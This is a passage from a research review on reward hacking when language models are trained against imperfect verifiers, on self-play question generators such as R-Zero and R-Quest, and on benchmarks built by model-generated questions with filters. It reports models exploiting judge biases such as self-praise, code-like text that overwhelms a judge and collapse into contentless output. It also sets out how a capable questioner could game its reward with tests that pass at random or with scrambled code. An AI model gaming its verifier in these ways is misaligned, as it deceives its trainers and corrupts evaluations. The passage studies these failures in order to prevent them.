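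The prompt for the comparison without a rubric probably exaggerated the reversal, because it required the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer, which favours the original model's style. On HealthBench questions the overall loss was only 0.24 points. Still, all three judges agreed on the direction. Training under the strong judge did reduce the loss. When GPT-5.4 alone rated the medical models, the overall loss was 2.3 points after training under the weak judge and just under 1 point after training under the strong one.

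A checklist for benchmark questions could easily have the same imbalance, because requiring a worked solution, units and several reasoning steps is much easier than listing every way a question can be badly posed. A generator could then meet every requirement with a question whose answer key is wrong. A better judge would not help, because it would apply the same checklist.

### How soon a generator finds a bias

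The judges in these runs had many weaknesses at once, so nobody can tell when the generator found any particular one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one bias at a time. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge checked only for a certain feature and added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had it. The feature was a particular word, a set format, a phrase of blessing, or a passage in which the answer praised itself. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the first judge's score alone served as the reference reward.

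Wang and colleagues did eight training runs with Qwen3-4B across two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health. In six runs the generator came to exploit the bias, starting between step 68 and step 478. They dated the start from the point at which both the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds. The generator never found the bias in the other two runs, where the bias favoured blessings in the instruction tasks and a set format in the health tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that such outputs were too rare in those runs for training to pick up.

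When exploitation began depended on whether the feature tended to occur in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, by dividing the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. Exploitation began by step 116 in the three runs where this ratio was between 0.9 and 1.1, and after step 450 in the two where it was below 0.6. Training towards better answers also reinforces features that often accompany them, but it slows the spread of features typical of bad answers.

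In the instruction tasks, the bias that took the generator longest to find, a bias for self-praise, did the most harm. The generator found it at step 478, so a developer who had stopped checking after 400 steps would have seen nothing wrong. The trained model scored 23.7 on a separate test of following instructions, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without any bias. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, the same model scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of the model trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge happens to reward the same habits.

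### An agent that overloaded its judge

A flaw that nobody had planted turned up in the verifier for Gaia2, a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software. For *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) had people write tasks for a simulated smartphone, such as updating contacts or finding the city where most of the user's friends live. The verifier combines a program with a learned judge. The program checks that the agent took the right actions in an allowed order, and the judge, a language model, compares free text, such as the wording of an email, with a reference.

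When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as a reward, an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code-like text. This overwhelmed the judge, which accepted messages that contained no meaningful information. It happened on search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user, so the program had little to test and the verdict depended mostly on the judge. Froger and colleagues stopped this by adding a check on the style of the message, but they don't report how often the exploit had worked.

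They also compared the verifier with human labels on 450 attempts at the tasks, made by various models run on the benchmark, and found 98 per cent agreement. An agent trained against the verifier may produce outputs that such a sample does not contain, as happened with the code-like messages.

In the most extreme outcome, the generator stops answering. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who saw a model's outputs collapse almost entirely into contentless text that its judge approved. In a later experiment in the same review, five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, so one run without a collapse is weak evidence that a judge is safe. The type of verifier also mattered in another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, where a model exploited a verifier that writes out its judgement but not one that works as a plain classifier.

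### The case that imperfect verifiers suffice

Some researchers have concluded that verifier errors are less of a problem, including Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026). According to Gupta and Joshi, Plesner and colleagues trained models to write programs, scored the programs with tests, and reversed some of the rewards at random. With up to 15 per cent of rewards reversed, a whole group of outputs at a time, the best validation score stayed within 2 points of a run with clean rewards.

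This is good evidence about random errors in a program's verdicts, and it agrees with the arithmetic experiments, but it doesn't extend easily to learned judges. Reversing even 10 per cent of rewards for individual outputs, instead of whole groups, lowered scores by 3 to 4.7 points. In the same study, training with a 4-billion-parameter language model as the verifier stalled at a score of 0.70, compared with 0.87 for a 30-billion-parameter verifier.

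*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the study of weak programming tests from the last section, is a stronger argument for tolerance because the errors in its tests are neither random nor planted. The tasks come from MBPP, a public set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project added about a hundred tests per task. One copy of a model trained on the original tests and another on the extra ones, with the same tasks, random seeds and computing budget. Both verifiers were programs. The study was preregistered, meaning its main predictions and the threshold for a meaningful difference were recorded before the results existed.

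After 400 steps, the copy with the weak tests had received 8.4 points more reward than the other, but on new tasks the two copies were only 0.2 points apart. The statistical upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the threshold of 1.5. The share of false positives among the rewarded programs did not clearly change, going from 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 per cent in the last. The share did not grow in two other model families either.

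The false positives were concentrated on tasks with weak tests, as an inspection before training had predicted. They made up 46 per cent of rewarded programs on those tasks and 2 per cent on the others. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so the tests rewarded existing mistakes, and the models did not learn to make more of them, at least at sizes up to 1.5 billion parameters.

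This result is less reassuring for a benchmark developer, who publishes the accepted outputs, than for someone who only wants a better model. An audit of all 2,821 false positives from the main model found that just under half were actually wrong programs. The extra tests had rejected most of the others for reasons such as errors in the tests themselves. So about 7 per cent of the programs that the weak tests accepted were wrong from the first training steps to the last, even though exploitation did not grow.

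### Why the results differ

It would be convenient if programs were safe and learned judges were not. The experiments do not divide that way.

| Experiment | Verifier used as reward | Origin of its errors | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | Program | Planted | Severe for some triggers, absent for others |
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Program | Natural | No growth |
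| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak judge | Learned | Natural | Grew during training |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judge | Learned | Natural | Present, no growth |
| Wang and colleagues | Learned | Planted | In six of eight runs |
| Froger and colleagues | Program and learned judge | Natural | Stopped after an added check |

Two studies from November 2026 look for what does separate these cases. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compared many flawed verifiers on a single task. A model had to cite which of ten features, such as the tool or the user's role, explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features matter in each. When this program provided the reward during training, the model's true score rose from 0.73 to an average of 0.87.

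One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Citing extra features never lowered that score, so the model learned to cite more than it needed, in one explanation eight where three would have been enough. By the end of the first of two runs, the flawed verifier's score was 0.94, while the true score had fallen to 0.67. Another verifier used an outdated copy of the rules with one rule missing. It often misjudged how good an explanation was but seldom misjudged which of two was better, and training against it did no harm.

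Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of outcome mainly from two properties of the verifier, which they could measure on sample explanations before training. These were how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, and whether it scores explanations too high or too low on average. Verifiers that often misrank and score too high reward some bad habit that the model can learn, and the model moves towards it. Those that misrank and score too low mostly fail to reward good work. For the same amount of misranking, the verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage. When the team repeated the work with other software and models, the direction of the effect held up, but the size of the damage did not. Padding caused a loss of 0.22 points in the original runs and between 0.02 and 0.10 in the repeats, and five attempts to explain the difference failed.

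One of the repeats suggests that better generators are more at risk. The padding reward did no clear damage to a small model with a starting score of 0.67, but it did clear damage after more preparatory training had raised that score to 0.76.

One of the flawed verifiers was a language model, and the rest were programs. Training with the language model did no measurable harm. The true score afterwards was 0.865, level with the exact program. The model misranked only 9 per cent of pairs and scored slightly too low on average. However, it only had to read which features an explanation cited, and a program did the rest. A judge that has to decide whether a whole exam question is sound can go wrong in many more ways.

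The distinction fits the rubric experiment reasonably well. In science, the weak judge gave undeserved credit almost five times as often as it withheld deserved credit. The strong judge also gave undeserved credit more often than it withheld deserved credit, but it made far fewer errors of either kind. Gupta and Joshi conclude that judges generally tend towards accepting, although they note exceptions.

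Weak tests are optimistic by nature, so optimism does not explain the MBPP result. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose a second factor, the number of prompts on which the verifier accepts the same mistake. They trained a model with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The verifier was a program that accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong answer to each problem. This kept the number of verifier errors constant while they varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

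Before training, about 13 per cent of rewarded answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5 per cent when a different wrong answer was rewarded for each problem. When the same wrong answer was rewarded for all 64 problems, the share averaged 16 per cent after training, and individual runs ranged from 2 to 56 per cent. The difference was much larger with GRPO on sampled outputs, as developers normally run it. The share fell by 10 percentage points with different wrong answers and rose by 66 with a shared one.

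This happens because all problems share one set of weights. When the verifier accepts a mistake on one problem, training makes that mistake more likely there and, to some extent, on other problems. An answer with a mistake the verifier rejects scores below the group average, so training makes the mistake less likely on every problem. If the verifier accepts a mistake on only one problem, training on all the others therefore counteracts it. The pattern disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, which prevented any carryover between problems.

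In a simplified version of the setup, a shared mistake tends to gain on the right answer when

u > V,

where V is the share of all outputs that pass and u is the share of prompts that accept the mistake. (More exactly, u gives more weight to prompts on which the model is likely to make the mistake and from which learning carries over strongly.) The number of different errors that the verifier accepts does not appear in this condition. In one test, Li and colleagues repaired the verifier in two ways that removed equally many errors. Removing the mistake that all problems shared led to accuracy 8 points higher than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points higher at a faster learning rate.

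They offer this only as a hypothesis about larger models, but it would explain much of the disagreement. A weak MBPP test accepts a particular wrong program for a particular task, whereas the checker in the arithmetic experiments rewarded "python" on every problem. The weak rubric judge's errors are probably more like the "python" case, because a judge that accepts an answer meeting only half of a two-part criterion can do so in any rubric. The MBPP result doesn't fit perfectly, because false positives held steady and the mechanism would predict a decline.

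A question generator seems likely to be on the unfavourable side. A wrong belief about blood lactate spoils the questions on one topic, but a judge that overlooks missing conditions can do so in probability, mechanics and economics. Harder questions may make this worse. If the condition above held for question writing and 95 per cent of drafts passed, a bad habit would spread only if the judge accepted it on nearly every topic. If the questions were so hard that only 40 per cent passed, the habit would spread if the judge accepted it on little more than 40 per cent of topics.

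## Training models to write questions

Nearly all the training experiments so far reward a model for its answers. The closest thing to training a benchmark writer is self-play, in which two models, often copies of the same one, train each other. The questioner writes questions and earns a reward when they are moderately hard for the solver, which then learns from them. Researchers do this to improve the solver and have little further use for the questions. But the questioner is a generator trained by reinforcement learning, so its questions show what might happen to a benchmark written the same way.

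### R-Zero's loop

R-Zero, a self-play system from 2025, uses no human-written questions or answers. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works for mathematics. The questioner and the solver start as copies of one model and take turns training with GRPO.

1. The questioner writes a question, and a frozen copy of the solver answers it several times (ten times in the experiments below).
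2. The most common answer becomes the majority answer. The agreement score, s, is the share of answers that match it.
3. The questioner's reward is highest when s is one half. It falls as the answers become more unanimous or more scattered, and there is a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch.
4. After these updates the questioner writes a large new set of questions, and a filter keeps those with s between 0.3 and 0.8.
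5. The solver trains on the questions that remain and earns a reward whenever it gives the majority answer. The next round begins with the updated solver.

The reward is highest for questions of medium difficulty because the solver learns little from questions that it always or never gets right. Since there is no answer key, the training loop estimates difficulty from how often the solver's answers to the same question agree. The agreement score is therefore the verifier, and the questioner trains against it.

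Suppose the solver answers Mira's question ten times and assumes in five of them that she puts the first ball back. Five answers are 25/64 and five are 5/14, so s is 0.5 and the questioner gets the highest possible reward. It would get the same reward for a complete, difficult question that the solver answers correctly five times out of ten. Answers can disagree because a question is hard or because it has no definite answer, and we can't tell which from the score.

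Both questions also pass the filter. If one more answer is 25/64, that becomes the majority answer, and the solver earns rewards for guessing that the ball is put back.

Mira's question passes checks that require several attempts to agree if the solver always makes the same assumption. If the solver's assumption varies between attempts, the question passes R-Zero's filter instead. The questioner earns less reward for a hard but sound question as the solver learns to answer it. An unanswerable question may earn reward for longer because the solver has no correct method to learn, although training on majority answers could eventually make the solver answer it consistently.

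### How the questions deteriorated

Li and colleagues ran this loop with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. They sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether each was valid. A question counted as valid if it was well posed, whatever the questioner's own answer, because the loop doesn't use that answer. In October 2026 they reported that the valid share had fallen from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. Each round updates the questioner five times, so the share nearly halved in about twenty updates.

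The filter lowered the share of valid questions. Only 27.64 per cent of the questions it kept in the fifth round were valid. These figures imply that it kept invalid questions about 1.7 times as often as valid ones. The earlier calculation for difficulty selection involved the same kind of multiplication, but assumed a much larger factor of nine.

This also helps explain the decline. The filter keeps questions with roughly the agreement scores that earn high rewards, so invalid questions probably earned higher rewards than valid ones on average. Rewarding difficulty could have lowered the share of valid questions even without this difference.

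Among 1,317 invalid questions from the solver's training sets, 29 per cent contained a contradiction, 27 per cent had no solution, 24 per cent were ambiguous and 14 per cent lacked information, as Mira's did. A solver that doesn't detect a contradiction can still produce answers, and these may match each other often enough to look like answers to a hard question.

To test whether the invalid questions harmed the solver, Li and colleagues built two training sets of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original set, and in the second set GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them, changing their difficulty as little as possible. The untrained model averaged 46.17 on seven mathematics benchmarks. Training on the original set raised the average to only 46.54, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.91. The repairs may have improved the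 questions in other ways too, since a much stronger model wrote them, but the experiment is good evidence that invalid questions were part of the problem.

### Many versions of the same question

The questioner also became repetitive. In a sample of 200 filtered questions from the fifth round, three types of question made up 59.5 per cent. Questions counted as the same type if they had the same mathematical setup and asked for the same thing, even if the numbers or wording differed.

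R-Zero's penalty was supposed to prevent this. It groups questions by BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, and each question's penalty is its group's share of the batch. But rewording a question can put it in a different group, so the penalty can miss repetition when the wording varies. The most common type of question was spread over 22 groups. If one type fills 40 per cent of a batch, each of its questions loses 0.4 when they all fall in one group, but less than 0.02 when they are spread evenly over 22.

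Repetition and invalidity may reinforce each other. The multiplication experiments in *Wrong the Same Way* suggested that a mistake spreads when the verifier accepts it on many prompts. Invalid questions may spread in a similar way when a questioner keeps reusing one faulty setup, although nobody has tested this in R-Zero.

### How reliable the validity labels are

All these validity figures depend on GPT-5.6-Sol, which makes mistakes. If its error rates stayed constant across rounds, the true decline was larger than the measured one. For example, if it accepted 10 per cent of invalid questions and rejected 5 per cent of valid ones, the true shares of valid questions would be about 78 per cent in the first round and 35 per cent in the fifth.

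Errors that depend on difficulty are more worrying. A judge may call a question invalid because it can't solve it, and the prompt that Li and colleagues used to label questions for their later training data counts a question as invalid if the model can't judge it reliably. This could exaggerate the decline if the questions became harder. On the other hand, GPT-5.6-Sol may miss that a question lacks a condition because it assumes the usual one, in which case even fewer questions were valid. Labels from mathematicians on a few hundred of the questions would help settle this.

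### Adding checks for validity and novelty

Li and colleagues then built R-Quest, which keeps R-Zero's basic loop but adds two checks. For the first, they trained the solver to write "INVALID" when a question is flawed. The training questions came from R-Zero's runs, and GPT-5.6-Sol labeled them. The solver earned 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection and lost 0.5 for rejecting a valid question, which discouraged it from rejecting every difficult question.

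During self-play, the solver first examines each new question nine times. If the share of "INVALID" responses, u, is more than half, the questioner's reward is 1/2 − u, which is negative. Otherwise the solver answers the question ten more times and the reward is

min(s, 1 − s),

provided that the question also passes the second check, for novelty. For this, a frozen copy of the original model compares the question with eight others from the batch, chosen at random. If it considers any of them the same type, the reward is zero. When a type makes up a share p of the batch, a question of that type passes with a probability of about (1 − p)^8. That is 43 per cent for a type that makes up a tenth of the batch but only 6 per cent for one that makes up three tenths.

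| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions, round one | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions, later rounds | 49.0% in round ten | 94.5–97.5% in rounds four to ten |
| Majority answer correct on valid questions, round ten | 2.06% | 54.69% |
| Share of the five most common question types, round five | 69.0% | 24.0% |
| Solver's average mathematics score, round ten | 34.60 | 51.92 |

The valid shares in the table come from questions sampled before any filtering, so the questioner itself had changed. R-Zero's share was higher in round ten than in round five, but its solver still ended far below the untrained model's 46.17. When Li and colleagues removed the validity check from R-Quest, the solver's scores also collapsed in the later rounds. The scores declined less when they removed only the novelty check.

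Comparing each question with sixteen others instead of eight reduced repetition further, but the solver scored lower. Li and colleagues suggest that the stricter check also removed harder variants of familiar questions, from which the solver could still have learned.

R-Quest's validity check is far from accurate. On 297 questions kept out of training, the solver from round ten caught 86 per cent of the invalid ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 73 per cent, so it also rejected about 40 per cent of the valid ones. R-Zero's solver, given the same instructions, never caught more than 26 per cent of the invalid questions. R-Quest's check worked well despite rejecting so many valid questions, which fits the earlier finding by Arunkumar and colleagues that verifiers which score too low do less damage than ones which score too high.

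However, GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the questions used to train the solver to reject invalid ones, and it also judged the final results. The questioner may therefore have learned to write questions that GPT-5.6-Sol would label valid, whether or not they are, and the figures of 94.5 per cent and above would not show this. GPT-5.6-Sol was not used to train R-Zero, so its judgements are more independent evidence of R-Zero's decline than of R-Quest's success.

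### What a more capable questioner could do

R-Zero's questioner is a small model that drifted towards questions that happened to pay. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, ask what the best possible questioner would do. In their system, one model plays both roles. As questioner, or "challenger", it plants a bug in real software and supplies tests that expose it. As solver, it tries to repair the bug. If some but not all of the solver's attempts succeed, the questioner earns

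1 − 1.8 × (share of attempts that succeed).

The questioner loses 0.8 if all or none of the solver's eight attempts succeed, and 1 if the bug fails a set of automatic consistency checks. The formula gives the highest reward for bugs that are almost impossible to repair, but eight attempts cannot reliably distinguish these from bugs that are impossible to repair. A bug that the solver repairs 5 per cent of the time will survive all eight attempts about two times in three. Wei and colleagues calculate that the questioner does best when the solver succeeds around 20 per cent of the time.

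A capable questioner could produce that rate without setting a real problem, by writing a test that ignores the repair and passes at random 20 per cent of the time. The questioner would get its best expected reward, but the solver would learn nothing useful because its repairs would not affect the result. Requiring the test to give the same result every time for the same program does not prevent this, because the test can use the text of the solver's code to compute a result that looks random across different repairs but never changes for any one of them. If the questioner can't alter the tests, it can put the random failure into the software and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find it.

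A second strategy works even when the questioner has much less freedom. The questioner picks one kind of problem of adjustable difficulty, such as multiplying long numbers, and adds digits as the solver improves. The solver's success rate stays near the questioner's target, and the solver never has to learn anything else. Wei and colleagues call such a questioner a "tunnel-vision" challenger. The questioner can get a similar effect by chaining several moderately hard problems together and adjusting the length of the chain.

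Ambiguous questions are a counterpart to the random test, and R-Zero's three dominant question types look like the beginnings of tunnel vision. Wei and colleagues note that even a superintelligent questioner might not design these strategies if it were unaware of its own situation, but it may not need to. The experiments with planted triggers showed that training can reinforce any trick that turns up often enough in the model's outputs. A test that passes at random is probably rare in ordinary output, but almost a quarter of R-Zero's questions were already invalid in the first round.

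The analysis is theoretical, and Wei and colleagues' own experiment did not end this way. The model improved by 10.4 points on one benchmark of software repairs and by 7.8 on another. It did nearly as well when the questioner's reward ignored the solver's success rate and depended only on the consistency checks. They think this rate, estimated from a few attempts, is too noisy for the questioner to learn much from. If so, the incentive behind these strategies was weak, and the experiment gives little evidence about what a stronger incentive would do. Wei and colleagues recommend basing the problems on large amounts of real material and stopping self-play before the questioner moves far from its original instructions.

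### Documents, real questions and a judge that keeps learning

Three other systems change different parts of the loop. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a subject into topics, searches the web for each one, and shows the questioner a document. The questioner uses the document to write a question and an answer, and the solver has to answer without seeing it. The questioner's answer replaces the majority vote among the solver's answers as the reference, so a wrong answer is no longer marked correct just because the solver gives it most often.

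With Qwen3-4B-Base, the solver averaged 43.1 across mathematics and general reasoning, compared with 40.6 for R-Zero and 41.8 for SPICE, a similar system that uses a fixed, curated collection of documents. With a smaller 3-billion-parameter model, SPICE did slightly better, which the researchers attribute to noise in web pages. These scores measure the solver's performance, so they are only indirect evidence about the questions.

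Hiding the document from the solvers could also introduce a new kind of fault into the questions. If the document says that Mira puts the ball back and the question leaves this out, the questioner's answer is correct for the document but not for the question as written. Solvers that see only the question will disagree, and the reward again peaks when half of them match the questioner's answer. A developer who hides documents should check that each question can be answered without its document.

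*D2Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from human-written questions with known answers. In each round the solver attempts a set of these questions, and those it gets right 40 to 80 per cent of the time become anchors. The questioner sees an anchor and its solution and writes a new question of similar difficulty. As the solver improves, harder questions become anchors. Choosing anchors at random lowered the average mathematics score from 51.35 to 49.22 with the 4-billion-parameter model and from 55.32 to 53.11 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

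Zhang and colleagues also measured an "acceptance rate", which is how often the solver's majority answer to a new question matched an answer from GPT-5.2, a stronger model. For the smaller model, this rose from 33.7 per cent before training to 76.5 per cent after three rounds, even though the questions became harder. The rate doesn't measure validity, because both models could answer as if Mira puts the ball back. GPT-5.2 also checked the majority answers used to train the solver, so it was not an independent judge of the result.

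The third approach updates the verifier as the other models improve. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) covers open-ended tasks as well as mathematics, and uses a learned judge to score the solver's answers. Training the judge on its own verdicts would reinforce its biases, so *J-Zero* derives the judge's training examples from how the answers were produced. One kind of example ranks the solver's answer above the questioner's answer to the same task, because only the solver is trained to answer well. The other ranks an answer assembled from solved subtasks above one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

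For the first three rounds, a version with a frozen judge improved as much as one whose judge kept learning, but then it levelled off. The version with the learning judge was still improving after ten rounds, and finished 1.66 points higher on tasks with checkable answers and 4.44 points higher on open-ended ones. Some of the judge's training labels were wrong, though. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the answer assembled from subtasks only 21 per cent of the time, but this later rose to between 70 and 80 per cent. Its agreement with the labels on the other kind of example fell from 88 to about 66 per cent.

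R-Quest provides some further evidence for updating the verifier. Its best average mathematics score over five rounds was 51.64 with a validity check that kept learning, 50.27 with no check, and 49.93 with a frozen check. The comparison is not conclusive, because the frozen check helped a little on programming and general reasoning.

J-Zero's judge would not solve the problem of invalid questions by itself, because it scores answers and does not check whether the task is well posed. The questioner gets a higher reward when the solver's answers score badly, and a contradictory task can cause this. Chu and colleagues choose the solver's training tasks by how much the scores vary between answers, which may exclude tasks that every attempt fails. But ambiguous tasks could still get through, as with R-Zero's filter.

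### When the questions are for evaluation

A model can improve for a while on a training set with many faulty questions, because the good ones can outweigh them. R-Zero's solver peaked at 49.10 in the third round, about three points above the untrained model, even though almost a quarter of the questions were invalid from the start. But in a benchmark, each faulty question adds directly to the error in the published scores.

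A benchmark also needs correct answers, and the majority answer is often wrong. In R-Quest's tenth round, it was correct for only 54.69 per cent of the valid questions. If a developer had published those questions with the majority answers as the key, only about half of the items would have had both a valid question and a correct answer. For R-Zero the figure would have been about 1 per cent. The measurement counted missing answers and undecided judgments as incorrect, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. A developer would probably use a stronger model to write the key, but that model could still make the same assumptions as the solver.

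Repetition also matters more. If 59.5 per cent of a 200-item benchmark came from three question types, 119 of its items would test only three tasks. A model that had learned those three tasks would look much better than it is, and the number of items would make its score seem too precise.

Self-play needs questions that are moderately hard for one solver, which changes as it learns, whereas a benchmark needs questions that distinguish between many models. Pratt and colleagues train a question writer for a goal closer to the benchmark's. They choose two solvers from a fixed set, let the writer try several questions on them, and reward it when exactly one solver answers its final question correctly.

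In the benchmark, the answer key is the three agreeing answers from a separate model. In training, the key is a single answer from the question writer's own current weights, which avoids help from a stronger model but makes training easier to exploit. Suppose the writer asks the solvers to flip a coin, and every response is random. The question succeeds if exactly one solver matches the key. With a single reference answer, this happens half the time, a higher rate than the 44.9 per cent that the best model on the benchmark achieved with its questions. Requiring three agreeing reference answers cuts the coin question's success rate to 12.5 per cent.

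Pratt and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say they have not seen such behaviour. Fewer than 1 per cent of the benchmark's final questions failed the three-answer check. They also found that training went better with a small reward for questions both solvers got right and a small penalty for questions neither got right. This may be because unclear questions tend to be ones that neither solver gets right.

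An ambiguous question could pass all these checks if each model resolved the ambiguity the same way every time. Suppose one solver always answers as if Mira puts the ball back, the other always answers as if she keeps it out, and the model that supplies the key answers the same way as the first. The question separates the two solvers perfectly, and all three reference answers agree. In a benchmark, this would look like a difference in ability, even though the solvers' answers differed only because of their interpretations of an incomplete question.

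## Benchmarks generated and filtered by language models

Most developers who build benchmarks with language models don't train the generator. They filter its drafts, return rejected drafts for revision, or search for instructions that make it write higher-scoring questions. The pressure to satisfy the verifier grows from one approach to the next. If this pressure lets flawed items into benchmarks, human checks of accepted items should reveal them. Several projects have done such checks, but they counted different things, so their figures are hard to compare.

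### Filtering without feedback

*BenchBench* compares six language models as question writers in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Each writer receives a summary of an existing benchmark's topics and quotas for topic, format and difficulty. A panel of ten models, including most of the writers, then answers the questions. Automatic rules catch items with a broken format. For some items, a judge reads the question, the answer key and a few of the panel's answers, then labels the item clean, ambiguous, not well posed or wrongly keyed.

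These checks removed 10.7 per cent of the 16,669 items, including 4 per cent of the questions that the writers had labelled easiest and 20 per cent of those labelled hardest. The difference could be because harder questions contain more faults or because the judge rejects sound questions that are difficult for it.

The researchers also measured discrimination, which is how strongly success on one item correlates with success on the others. A useful item has high discrimination because strong models tend to get it right and weak models tend to get it wrong. Writers that lost more items to the filter also had lower average discrimination in their remaining items (correlation −0.62). The researchers suggest that many question sets look hard because of ambiguity and wrong answer keys, which add noise to the scores.

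This explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because it compares only six writers. Much of the correlation comes from GPT-5-mini, which lost the fewest items and had the highest discrimination. Among the other five writers, the correlation is only about −0.15. It also doesn't measure whether an individual faulty item discriminates poorly.

Two people audited a sample of the generated items, and 146 items received complete labels from both. At least one auditor found a fatal flaw in five of these, or 3.4 per cent. The reported agreement rate of 97.3 per cent implies that they disagreed on four items, so they agreed on only one of the five flaws. When they rated ambiguity on a five-point scale, they disagreed more than chance would predict. The sample included items of varying quality, some of which the filter had flagged, so 3.4 per cent does not estimate the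 share of accepted items that are faulty.

### Human checks of two filters

In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) came closer to measuring that share. They built a benchmark for retrieval systems, which search large document collections for relevant passages. GPT-5 combines up to four facts from financial reports, laws or patents into a question and writes several versions of it. A smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, then applies five tests to each version. The question must make sense without its source document, not give away its answer, require exactly the chosen facts, be clearly worded, and have a single answer. The pipeline discards any version that fails a test.

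An earlier filter checks the facts, for instance whether each is complete and informative. To evaluate both filters, eight researchers judged 480 cases, half of which had passed, by the same criteria as the model. They found faults in 20 of the 240 passed cases, or 8.3 per cent. Cho and Lee report this as 4.2 per cent because they divide by all 480 cases. But rejected cases can't enter the benchmark, so the share among passed cases is what matters to its users. Among passed questions alone, 12 of 120 were faulty, or 10 per cent.

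The share of accepted items that were wrong was much lower in *VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a system that makes training data for models that read images. One model wrote a question, an answer and a description of a picture, and another model drew the picture. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, then checked whether the picture matched a sentence stating the answer, such as "The red cube is to the left of the blue sphere". If the picture failed, the system could edit it or discard the whole item. The researchers followed one run by hand until it had produced 100 accepted items, which took 140 attempts, and found that one of the 100 was wrong.

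| Human label and filter verdict | RARE, questions | VisionFoundry |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, accepted | 12 | 1 |
| Faulty, rejected | 61 | 30 |
| Sound, accepted | 108 | 99 |
| Sound, rejected | 59 | 10 |

The VisionFoundry run gives all three quantities needed for the earlier formula. Of the generated items, 78 per cent were valid (v), and the judge accepted 91 per cent of the valid items (T) and 3 per cent of the faulty ones (F). The same calculation doesn't work for RARE, because the researchers chose equal numbers of questions that the filter had passed and failed. In that sample, the filter accepted 16 per cent of the faulty questions. If it normally passes 80 per cent of all questions, and the human verdicts in the table are typical, then it accepts 44 per cent of the faulty ones.

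Two differences could explain why VisionFoundry's accepted items were so much cleaner. Its judge compares one sentence with one picture, which is much easier than deciding whether a question requires exactly four given facts. The judge is also a leading model, whereas RARE uses a small model to check questions written by a stronger one. *Variation in Verification* found errors harder to detect in that situation.

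VisionFoundry's judge also checks the picture against the sentence without access to the question, a limitation that matters more in a benchmark than in training data. For example, whether a dog is to the left of a statue may depend on whether "left" means the viewer's left or the statue's. The sentence can match the picture under one reading while the question remains ambiguous.

Training results can't substitute for this kind of audit. Zhou, Yin and colleagues replaced their judge with the much smaller model they were training, then trained it on the resulting 10,000 items. The model still improved on all five tests of visual perception, much as R-Zero's solver improved at first despite many invalid questions.

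SkillGenBench, another benchmark built from generated candidates, selected its items by manual inspection, which kept 187 of 678 candidates, or 28 per cent. The rest were not necessarily faulty, since an inspector can also reject an item for being trivial or repetitive. But a developer may have to discard most candidates when people make the final choice.

### Returning the verifier's reasons

In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether models can apply knowledge, separately from whether they have it. They started with Korean exam questions and wrote new ones that use the same knowledge but require more steps to apply it. A filter that only accepts or rejects a draft gives the generator little information, but in *KLEAR* the generator also receives the reason its draft failed.

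GPT-5.5 first lists the rules and facts behind an exam question. It then writes a new multiple-choice question that must rely only on these. A separate call to GPT-5.5 solves the new question and checks it against eleven criteria, including whether the answer key is correct, whether only one option is right, and whether a solver could reach the answer by a shortcut. Finally, the much weaker GPT-5-nano tries the question. If it answers correctly, the question counts as too easy.

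The generator gets one chance to revise a draft that fails. The revision prompt lists each criterion the draft failed and the auditor's reason. If the draft met every criterion but the weak model answered it correctly, the generator has to find and remove the shortcut that made this possible. The auditor and the weak model then check the new version.

Of 1,964 drafts, 294 passed on the first attempt and another 329 passed after revision. Some of these revisions may have passed the audit without improving the question. For instance, if the auditor rejects a draft because "the case description gives away the rule", the generator might remove a detail that a solver needs.

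The auditor's records show that this risk is real. Before revision, the auditor found about 80 failures on three basic criteria: a correct answer key, a single right option and a question with only one reading. Revision fixed nearly all of them but introduced 128 new ones. Most drafts went back for other problems, such as an easy shortcut, and some became invalid when the generator tried to fix those problems. The count of 128 includes only the failures the auditor caught.

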